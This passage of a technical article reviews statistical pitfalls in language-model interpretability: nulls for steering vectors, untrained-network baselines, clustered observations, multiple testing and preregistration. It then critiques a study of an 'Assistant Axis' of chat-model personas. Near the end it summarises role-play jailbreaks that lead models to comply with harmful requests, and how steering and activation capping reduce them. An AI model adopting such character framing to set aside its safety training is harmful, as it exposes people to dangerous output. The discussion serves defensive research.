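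The same narrow space makes it hard to show that two directions are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson reports no similarity above 0.10 between OLMo's refusal and judgment directions, against a null 95th percentile of 0.41, and interprets this as active separation. But if the null cosines are roughly normal, more than a third of random pairs would be that close to perpendicular, so the result shows only a lack of detectable alignment.

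### Three nulls for one steering vector

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three nulls on the same steering vector, which was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector was the average difference in activations between the positive and negative members of contrast pairs. Adding it at layer 28 moved the model's preference towards the desired answer by an average of 4.23 logits (units of log-odds) across 128 questions.

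They then built 320 directions of each kind:

- **Random directions** were drawn uniformly from the whole activation space.
- **PCA directions** were drawn uniformly from the subspace of the top eight components.
- **Sign-randomised directions** used the original contrast pairs, but with the positive and negative labels of each pair swapped with probability one half before averaging.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They fixed the analysis and a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance, and adjusted the p-values to account for testing three nulls.

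| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws matching the observed effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector's average effect passed against random and PCA directions but narrowly failed against sign-randomised ones. It would have passed with two matching draws instead of four, and it passes all three comparisons at the usual 5% level.

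For directions drawn uniformly from an eight-dimensional subspace, the average squared cosine with the steering vector is one eighth of the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. The standard deviation of 0.34 in the table therefore implies that about 91% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the top eight components. Comparing the steering vector with random directions from the whole space mainly tests whether it lies in this subspace.

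Luo and colleagues also required the vector to help consistently across questions, and it failed this part of the test against all three nulls. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering pushed the model noticeably in the wrong direction on at least seven questions. They don't know how sensitive this part of the test is, so they treat the failure as a lack of evidence for consistency rather than evidence against it.

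### Why sign-randomised directions stay close to the original

Swapping labels at random removes the concept from the direction only on average, because positive and negative versions of the concept are equally likely. Each draw can still point strongly along the concept or directly against it.

Let D₁, …, D_K be the differences within the K pairs, and u the unit vector along their mean. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines in three steps:

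1. A sign-randomised mean has a component along u with standard deviation equal to the root mean square of Dₖ′u, divided by √K.
2. Its total length is about the root mean square length of the Dₖ, also divided by √K.
3. Dividing the component by the length cancels √K. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

A = (root mean square of Dₖ′u) / (root mean square length of Dₖ)

For this steering vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs does not reduce A. A more consistent concept increases it because more of each difference lies along the mean, which makes the null harder to reject. Luo and colleagues calculated the spread for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related Qwen series, and found values from 0.44 to 0.92.

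The earlier example with four contrast pairs shows what is lost. The differences are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a mean of (2, 0). Of the 16 ways to swap labels, two give a mean of length 2 along coordinate 1. Another eight give a mean whose absolute cosine with the original mean is 0.89, but whose length is only 1.12. The remaining six give a mean with no component along coordinate 1.

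A test based on length can tell the original from those eight shorter vectors. Once all the vectors are rescaled to have the same overall effect on the model, as in *SteerCheck*, their original lengths no longer matter. The eight then become near-copies of the original or its opposite, and the four that point the same way as the original should steer the model almost as well.

### A valid test may not separate similar directions

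Luo and colleagues distinguish whether a null is valid from whether the test can separate the observed vector from similar directions. For sign-randomised directions, validity requires that the positive and negative labels within each pair be exchangeable under the null. How closely the draws resemble the observed vector doesn't affect validity, but it matters a great deal for whether the test can separate that vector from similar directions.

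They recorded the cosine and the effect of all 960 directions to see how similar a direction must be to produce a similar effect. The table shows averages for groups of directions with similar cosines.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect | Share of the observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
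| 0.69 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 4.23 | 100% |

A direction about 73 degrees from the steering vector (a cosine of 0.30) had almost three quarters of the steering vector's effect and would also beat 95% of random directions. Beating random directions is therefore poor evidence that the vector is *the* direction for a concept. The groups mix directions from all three nulls, which differ in more than their cosines, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of similarity to the steering vector. Still, the correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 among sign-randomised directions alone.

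The four sign-randomised draws that matched the observed effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the steering vector, so they are better described as slightly altered copies of it than as directions without the concept. The p-value of 0.016 is still valid if the labels are exchangeable, but missing the 0.01 threshold is little evidence about whether the vector works. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside any such p-value, since both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

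Directions for switching from English to French were tested to show that a vector could pass. They passed against all three nulls in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, the sign-randomised null in this experiment used balanced patterns, with exactly eight swaps in every block of 16 pairs. Balancing cancels the mean difference completely, but it can also make p-values too small. The passes were also sensitive to small departures from exchangeability.

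Even a clear rejection of the null would not establish which concept the vector represents. In the sycophancy pairs, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so the vector could represent disagreement. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each presented once by a user who was wrong and once by a user who was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, and in three it also lowered the score for agreeing with a correct one. That pattern fits a tendency to contradict the user better than a concern for truth, and no null built from the original pairs could have revealed it.

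### A network that has learned nothing

The nulls so far change the direction but keep the trained model. Another approach is to apply the same analysis to an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example using BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the network, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and applied PCA. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe (a classifier trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

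These two results probably have different explanations. In the November 2026 revision, the researchers say they deliberately left the component correlations uncorrected for multiple testing and don't expect them to survive correction. With 50 components and a 5% threshold, two or three would correlate with meaningless labels by chance. The component correlations may well be ordinary false positives, like the brain regions in the dead salmon.

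The probe's accuracy on held-out sentences is harder to attribute to chance, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about the words in a sentence. Suppose the network gives each word a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions and averages the vectors of a 20-word sentence. If "terrible" occurs once, projecting the average onto its vector gives 1/20, or 0.05, plus noise from the other 19 words. The noise has a standard deviation of √19/(20√768), or about 0.008, so the contribution from "terrible" is about six standard deviations. A probe can learn from such averages which words go with bad reviews, even though the random vectors encode nothing about sentiment.

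*No Training Required* (2019) uses this principle to build sentence encoders that multiply word embeddings by a random matrix and pool the results. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites earlier work in which probes on randomly initialised encoders reached 80.7% accuracy on a standard sentiment task. On its own data, probes on untrained networks averaged 57.8% accuracy, with a maximum of 76%.

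More data would help distinguish the two explanations, because a chance correlation tends to fade as the analyst adds reviews, while an association carried by the words becomes more significant. Shuffling the labels can't separate the words' contribution from learned structure. The test is exact for a direction chosen without the labels, but its null hypothesis is that labels and activations are unrelated. When the activations carry information about the words, that hypothesis is false in both trained and untrained networks. Rejecting it is therefore correct, but doesn't show that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

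### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests for learned structure by repeating the whole analysis on networks with fresh random weights and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value formula is the same as for label shuffles, with random networks in place of shuffles. The revised version applies the test to three tasks, using 100 random networks for the sentiment and grammar tasks.

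For sentiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. BERT's advantage over those networks rose in later layers, but with 768 coordinates and only 900 training sentences per probe, the probes may have been too noisy for it to reach significance. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT fails to learn sentiment.

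For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers do significantly better than the random networks. Much of this information is already in the individual words, which an untrained network also receives.

The third task was to predict the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The comparison network kept the trained word embeddings but had randomised later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because both networks had the same embeddings, this result supports a claim about what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether any part of the network had learned about location.

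The revised paper lists random rotations of the activations as a possible null, but they leave the statistic unchanged. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activations, so PCA returns the same scores and an ordinary linear probe has the same accuracy. Rotations are useful for testing whether a concept lines up with individual neurons, but they can't test whether its labels are associated with the scores on a component.

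The choice of statistic also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes on random networks can be surprisingly accurate, and instead measures how many bits are needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. This number also reflects how hard the labels are to learn, and it differs greatly between trained and random networks. By contrast, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that common quality scores for sparse autoencoders were often similar for trained and random networks, so a high score of this kind can't show that a feature was learned.

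An analyst can report both a label shuffle and an untrained baseline, since they test different claims. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measures the average cosine, over 200 words, between a model's direction for a word and its direction for images of what the word names. It reassigns image classes to words to test whether the alignment depends on the correct pairing, and compares the results with an untrained network to see how much training increases the alignment. Steering has no equivalent untrained baseline, because an untrained language model has no meaningful behaviour to change.

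## Counting independent observations and repeated looks

Even with a suitable null distribution, a test of a direction can overstate significance if the analyst counts related inputs as independent observations, or runs many tests and reports the best one. Both errors can affect the test even when the direction was chosen without using the labels.

### How many observations there are

Tokens from one document share a topic and style, and prompts built from one template share most of their words. Safety benchmarks often expand a modest number of templates into many prompts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the prompt count then overstates how much information the prompts contain.

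The standard correction is the design effect, which comes from survey sampling. If observations come in groups of m, and two observations from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by this factor. Suppose an analyst records 50 tokens from each of 200 prompts, and scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 640 independent ones. If the analyst ignores this when testing a label that all tokens in a prompt share, such as whether the prompt is formal, the standard error is about four times too small. A nominal 5% test then rejects a true null hypothesis about 62% of the time.

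Recording more tokens per prompt hardly increases the effective sample size, whereas doubling the number of prompts doubles it. With 500 tokens from each prompt, the effective sample size rises from 637 to 664, and it can never exceed 200/0.3, or 667, without more prompts.

Labels that vary within a prompt reduce the effective sample size less. For a correlation between scores and labels, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρₛρᵧ, where ρₛ and ρᵧ are the within-prompt correlations of the scores and the labels. If ρᵧ is 0.1 instead of 1, the same 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 4,000 independent ones.

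Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how questions that share a passage affect the standard errors of Anthropic models' benchmark scores. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the standard error was 1.10 times as large. The same calculation applies to PCA scores, although Miller measured accuracy.

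Standard errors corrected for grouping become unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a customary minimum of about 50 groups and reports that a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

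### Shuffling and splitting whole groups

A permutation test can avoid these approximations if the analyst shuffles the labels among the units that received them. When all prompts from a template have the same label, those units are the templates. When the label varies from token to token, as with nouns and verbs, the analyst can compute one difference per prompt and test whether the mean of the 200 differences is zero.

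Shuffling groups stays exact with few groups, but the small number of possible arrangements limits how low the p-value can go. With six templates, three per label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no one-sided p-value can be below 0.05. Ten templates allow 252 assignments and a minimum of 0.004. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) sorts posts into three layers by age and tests whether the distances between layers follow a particular order. It has 210 observations, but there are only six ways to rearrange three labels, so p can't fall below 1/6. The paper therefore also picks an ordering in one period and checks whether it recurs in another, and it finds no stable ordering.

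The analyst must also keep groups together when splitting the data, including into folds for cross-fitting. Otherwise a classifier can recognise the template instead of the concept. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, asked models to list animals and used 30 principal components to predict when a model would switch category, for example from farm animals to sea animals. They let no category appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier had to rely on something that switches have in common.

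According to the paper, every test treats each generated list as one observation, but the steering experiment pools individual switches from 100 lists. At one layer, steering raised the switch rate of Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.70. If the random-direction control stayed near 0.29, that difference would be about six standard errors even with each list counted as one observation. Smaller effects at other layers might not be significant if counted this way. All the lists also answer the same prompt, so the p-values apply only to that prompt.

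### Models from the same family

Comparisons across models have the same problem, because models in a family share an architecture and training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested four measures of how much a model shares its representations across languages. It correlated each measure with transfer, which is how well the model performs in other languages after further training in English only. The 21 models came from five families.

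They shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times across all 21 models and another 10,000 times only within families.

| Measure | Correlation with transfer | p, shuffling all models | p, shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO (how often tokens have neighbours from other languages) | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| ANC (how similarly each neuron responds to translations) | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
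| GMM dominance (overlap of languages after PCA) | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| CKA (similarity of overall geometry) | 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.931 |

In the third column, ILO and ANC look equally convincing because both have the smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles allow. But the families differ so much that the correlation between ANC and transfer stays high even after shuffling within families. Holmström and colleagues say the effective sample for comparing families is "closer to five" than to 21.

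The 0.405 doesn't show that ANC is unrelated to transfer within families. ANC's correlations with transfer were 0.90, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.70 in the four families with several models. With the average within-family correlation as the test statistic, a normal approximation would give a one-sided p of about 0.03 for ANC and 0.003 for ILO. The correlation across all 21 models is less sensitive to relationships within families because differences between families dominate it. Model size could also explain ILO's result, since models within a family differ mainly in size and larger ones may score higher on both ILO and transfer. Holmström and colleagues control for size across all the models, but not in the within-family test.

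### The best of many tests

A typical search covers several components, layers, token positions and concepts. If an analyst tests ten independent components at the 5% level and none is related to the label, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing ten components at each of 32 layers and three token positions against five concepts takes 4,800 tests, which would produce about 240 false positives on average if no component were related to any concept.

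A Bonferroni correction handles this, but it is unnecessarily strict when the tests overlap, as they do for neighbouring layers. The maximum statistic adjusts to the overlap:

1. Compute the test statistic for every component, layer, position and concept in the search, and record the largest.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping groups together, and apply the same shuffle everywhere.
3. Recompute all the statistics and record the largest again.
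4. Repeat, and count how often the shuffled maximum is at least as large as the observed one.

A correlation of 0.18 across 200 inputs has a p-value of about 0.01 if the component was chosen in advance, but about 0.10 if it is the best of ten. Components from the same layer have uncorrelated scores, so a test based on the maximum statistic is barely more lenient than a Bonferroni correction. If the test statistics from ten layers had correlations of 0.9 with one another, the 5% threshold would fall from about 2.8 standard errors to 2.4.

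Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this method in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* to search about 32,000 features of a small Qwen model. They compared philosophical answers to introspective questions with answers to practical requests, such as recipes. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest difference across all features averaged 1.43, and 95% of these maxima lay between 0.60 and 3.34. No shuffle reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

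The same maxima can serve as a test for any single feature. The feature the paper studies most closely has a difference of 11.87, also far above them. However, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled individual answers, and their roughly 4,000 answers came from only 40 prompts. In the extreme case where all answers to a prompt had identical feature values, shuffling whole prompts would make the null maxima roughly ten times as large. They would average about 14 and sometimes exceed 30, so 31.55 would be borderline and 11.87 unremarkable. Real answers to the same prompt vary, so the correct null maxima lie between these values and the ones the paper reports. The maximum statistic can't correct for shuffling the wrong units.

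Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, deals with both problems. Robbani tests whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups as similar when their answers to opinion surveys are similar. The search covers 1,089 locations in the model, of which 1,024 are attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Each demographic category averages about 28 groups, which form 378 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.34 would have a p-value of around 10⁻¹¹. But when Robbani shuffled whole groups and took the best head each time, the 95th percentile of the null distribution was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the category.

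| Groups defined by | Correlation at best head | Held-out correlation | p, corrected for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 | <0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 | <0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | <0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 | <0.0005 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.0155 |

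The maximum statistic corrects the p-value but not the size of the largest correlation. Robbani estimated the size separately, by choosing the head on some of the prompt wordings or groups and measuring its correlation on the others. This correction to the size is largest when the signal is weak.

### When to control the false discovery rate

Bonferroni and the maximum statistic limit the chance of even one false positive, which is appropriate when a paper highlights its single best result. An analyst who wants a list of candidates for further experiments can usually accept a few false positives, and may prefer to limit their expected share of the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by finding the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the K p-values is at most 0.05k/K, then keeping the results with the k smallest p-values.

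Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. At a 5% false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for these five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure keeps four results. Bonferroni would keep two. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

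K must include every test the analyst ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, enforces this by correcting across all pairwise comparisons, including those the user does not plan to report.

Correcting for repeated tests doesn't correct for dependent observations. Holmström and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 20 correlations, from four measures on each of five tasks. ANC's correlations remained significant after the correction on all five tasks, even though ANC failed the within-family test.

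### How many shuffles are enough

A permutation p-value from B shuffles can't be below 1/(B + 1). All five representations in Zhao's study reached this minimum, which is 0.00498 for 200 shuffles. Regressions on those representations explained between 63% and 79% of the variance in held-out scores, so identical p-values don't mean equally strong associations. Zhao states that 0.00498 is the minimum attainable, which a reader might otherwise not realize.

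The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be, which matters most when the analyst corrects for several tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reruns its whole classification procedure on 200 sets of shuffled labels at each layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.00498. A Bonferroni correction for more than ten layers could never give a significant result, because 11 × 0.00498 is above 0.05. A thousand tests would need at least 19,999 shuffles each. The maximum statistic needs far fewer, since one set of shuffles covers the whole search.

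More shuffles also make the p-value more precise. If none of 200 shuffles reaches the observed value, the p-value from all possible shuffles could still plausibly be as high as 0.015.

Extra label shuffles take little compute for a direction found without the labels, because the scores stay fixed. Some classifiers allow a similar shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, uses a linear probe whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so each shuffle needs only another multiplication. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles at each of 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

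### Undisclosed analytic choices

An analyst can run a single test and still have had many ways to reach a significant result. If they look at the data before deciding whether to standardise the coordinates, which outliers to drop and which token to use, different data might have led them to different choices. Five layers, three token positions and three yes-or-no decisions make 120 possible analyses. Choices made without using the labels don't invalidate a label-blind test, but they can still change its conclusion.

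In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter for circuits, which are sets of internal connections said to produce a behaviour. The study used one model, GPT-2 small, and one task. Mahale varied seven choices, with each option taken from a published implementation, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and fixed code turned each circuit into a short claim about its location in the model and its size.

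Two combinations of choices gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that there is a large circuit in the early layers, followed by the claim that there is a small one in the late layers (28.5%). Fixing one choice at a time reduced the disagreement only modestly.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of how well the circuit works | 59.4% |
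| Way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Objective used to find the circuit | 70.2% |
| Rule for choosing the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The seed determined which prompts the analysis sampled. An ordinary p-value or confidence interval accounts only for variation from this sampling, which contributed almost nothing to the disagreement here.

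Part of the 73.2% comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the circuits carry some information. Mahale doesn't compute a p-value across the 7,561 combinations because they form a designed grid and aren't independent observations.

For PCA directions, an analyst can run a smaller version of the same exercise and report the result for every reasonable combination of layer, token position and scaling. An analyst who can list all the options can also include them when computing the maximum statistic for each shuffle.

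### What preregistration can and cannot fix

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the results. It stops the analyst from choosing among analyses afterwards and can remove the need for a multiple-testing correction. *Excess Separability* tests one number fixed in advance, so it doesn't have to correct across layers. It does recommend Benjamini–Hochberg when an auditor tests several models or benchmarks. *SteerCheck* had to report a narrow failure because its threshold was already fixed.

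Plans often need to change, and a dated record lets readers judge the changes. Mahale logged each deviation from the plan and noted whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. One of the seven planned objectives for finding circuits crashed every time, which reduced the grid from 18,480 combinations to 15,840.

But preregistering a poor rule doesn't make it informative. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen preregistered a screen of 50 features for ones that switch the model from one coherent style to another when steered. The screen found no convincing cases, but it couldn't have detected the feature that motivated it, because the rule didn't cover the way that feature behaves. They therefore give no estimate of how common such features are. Running the rule on the known example before preregistration would have revealed the problem.

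Preregistration also does not make a conclusion robust to reasonable alternatives. If two teams had each preregistered one of Mahale's 7,561 successful combinations at random, both would have avoided selective reporting, but they would still have reached different conclusions almost three times out of four.

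## Applying the steps to published studies

Lu and colleagues' January 2026 study of the Assistant Axis uses PCA to map the characters a chat model can play. It makes three of the four kinds of claim about a component: that the component is more than noise, that one input lies at its end, and that an outside label is associated with its scores. The study is a good first case because readers can trace most of the data behind each claim.

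### How the role vectors were made

Lu and colleagues used a language model to help write a list of 275 roles, such as *gamer* and *oracle*, with five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B then answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role and model. A second language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (still calling itself an AI) or not in character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the fully and partly in-character answers, keeping any group with at least ten answers. A role could therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They ran PCA on 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

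These rows are not independent, because at least 188 of the 275 roles must have supplied two vectors for Qwen. Any split or shuffle should therefore keep a role's vectors together.

The pairs also affect what PCA can find. A "fully" vector differs from its "somewhat" partner mainly in whether the model still calls itself an AI, so the sorting may have put an Assistant-like contrast into the table before PCA ran. Running PCA on the "fully" vectors alone would test this. An analysis of 240 character traits, which had no such split, gives some reassurance because its first component ran from traits like *calm* and *conscientious* to traits like *flippant* and *mercurial*.

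### Noise, and agreement between models

Four components explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors for Gemma, eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. Noise would need far more components to reach 70%. With 377 rows and Llama's 8,192 coordinates, it would need at least 180, because the largest noise component has only about 1.5 times the average share of variance. The full random-matrix calculation gives about 230. These results rule out noise, which was already unlikely for a table of averaged activations.

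Agreement between models is more informative. Lu and colleagues computed each role's cosine similarity with a component (a rescaled score) and correlated these values between models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to zero |

Each model's PCA ran without the other models' activations, so one model's scores can serve as an outside label for another's, and a test that shuffles whole roles needs no correction for double dipping. If the 275 roles are independent, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so even the correlation of 0.56 between the third components of Qwen and Llama would be highly significant. But those components share only about 31% of their variance, compared with at least 85% for the first components.

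Comparing components by their order may understate the agreement between models. Gemma's second component could resemble a mixture of the other models' second and third components, and comparing whole subspaces would show this. Agreement also doesn't rule out confounds in the shared materials. All three models played the same roles and answered the same questions, so if *bard* and *ghost* produce more poetic prose than *analyst* in every model, the first component could partly measure prose style.

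This problem is worse in the comparison with Gemma's base model, the version before it was trained to act as an assistant. The base model's first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model. But the base model was given the finished model's answers instead of generating its own, so both sets of activations came from identical text. The result shows that the two models represent that text similarly, but not that the base model would organise characters this way when generating text itself.

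Lu and colleagues named the components by reading the roles at each end. Gemma's first component has *bohemian*, *trickster* and *bard* at one end and *engineer*, *analyst* and *researcher* at the other. Both "similar to the Assistant" and "analytical rather than artistic" fit these roles. Lu and colleagues appropriately put question marks after the names they gave all the third components. In the BERT experiment described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. A different list of roles could also change the names of Lu and colleagues' components.

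### The position of the default Assistant

To check their name for the first component, Lu and colleagues projected a vector that PCA had not used onto the top ten components. This vector was the model's average activation when it answered the same questions as itself rather than in a role, with either a neutral system prompt or none. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the vector was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

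This is a real test on fresh data, since the default vector could have landed in the middle. But 0.03 is a fraction of the distance between two extreme roles, not a p-value, and it doesn't measure how many roles lie beyond the default.

If 400 role scores were normally distributed, their range would be about six standard deviations and only about one role would lie beyond the default, giving a one-sided p-value of 2/401, or about 0.005. If a fifth of the roles were instead bunched in the last 3% of the range, p would be about 0.2. Bunching is plausible because the "somewhat" vectors come from answers in which the model still called itself an AI.

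A rank test would need three changes:

- **Count roles instead of measuring distance.** The p-value is the share of vectors at least as far towards the Assistant end, including the default itself.
- **Treat every vector alike.** The default should either go into the PCA with the roles, or each role should be scored on a direction found without it. Here the role scores are in-sample and the default's is held-out. That works against an extreme result, though the shrinkage should be slight for such a strong component.
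- **Make the references in the same way.** The judge filtered the role answers but not the default ones, and only the roles had prompts asking for a character. The default is therefore not exchangeable with the roles even if it has no special place among characters.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) comes closer to this design. It studies how personas of one model recognise text written by other personas, using the Assistant as the reference. The researchers repeated the calculation with each of 22 other personas as the reference. For seven of the eight personas with a distinctive style, the Assistant was among the three best references out of 23. For personas resembling the Assistant, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd. A single ranking among 23 can't give a p-value below 1/23 (0.043). The eight rankings share a model and a set of candidates, so multiplying their probabilities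 would overstate the evidence.

The position of the default also failed to replicate in Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model. The default did not lie at one end of the first component, which did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest. Lu and colleagues report this in an appendix. The claim that the main axis of persona variation measures similarity to the Assistant therefore holds in three of the four models they describe.

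### The component or the contrast vector

Lu and colleagues recommend using a contrast vector, the default activation minus the average of the "fully" role vectors, because the first component may mean something else in another model. They call this vector the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in all three models.

A cosine of 0.71 is far larger than random directions would typically give, but covariance-matched random directions typically give larger cosines than unmatched ones. For Gemma, the first four components together explain 70% of the variance, so the first must explain at least 17.5%, and the typical cosine of a covariance-matched direction with it is at least √0.175, or 0.42. The same argument gives at least 0.30 for Qwen and 0.19 for Llama. A cosine of 0.71 is therefore clearly unusual for Llama but may be less than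 twice the typical value for Gemma.

The recommendation makes sense for steering. But a contrast vector can be computed in any model, whatever the structure of its activations, so finding one isn't evidence that the Assistant has a special place among personas. The evidence for that is the component, which PCA found without using the default vector. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of persona features, builds a similar contrast direction but compares it with a random control and uses it "only as a measurement scale".

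### Steering and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested steering on fresh prompts, using 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from an existing dataset. Each jailbreak tells the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, and steering along the first component had similar effects.

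This comparison shows that the first component and the contrast vector are interchangeable for some purposes. It doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to them, because they are too similar for one to serve as a control for the other. Covariance-matched directions with an equal overall effect on the model would be a better control.

Lu and colleagues also tested activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation falls below a set value along the axis. The best setting cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks. They used the same jailbreak results to choose that setting from a grid of layer ranges and thresholds, so the figure is somewhat too favourable. With 1,100 independent prompts, the standard error of a harm rate is about 1.4 points, and picking the best of several dozen settings might exaggerate the reduction by three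 or four points. Even if the independent units were the dataset's 44 harm categories instead of the prompts, the standard error would be about seven points. The reported cut is at least 39 points, so selection can't explain most of it.

A further test relates positions on the axis to later behaviour. Each conversation began with one of 275 role prompts and one of ten harmless questions, followed by one of 440 harmful questions in the second turn. The position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r between 0.39 and 0.52, p < 0.001). The harm rates were not used to build the axis, so double dipping isn't a concern. Even if only the 275 roles, rather than all 2,750 first turns, count as independent observations, a correlation of 0.39 is more than six standard errors from zero.

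### Sampling noise in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built the contrast vector for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Cosine similarities with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

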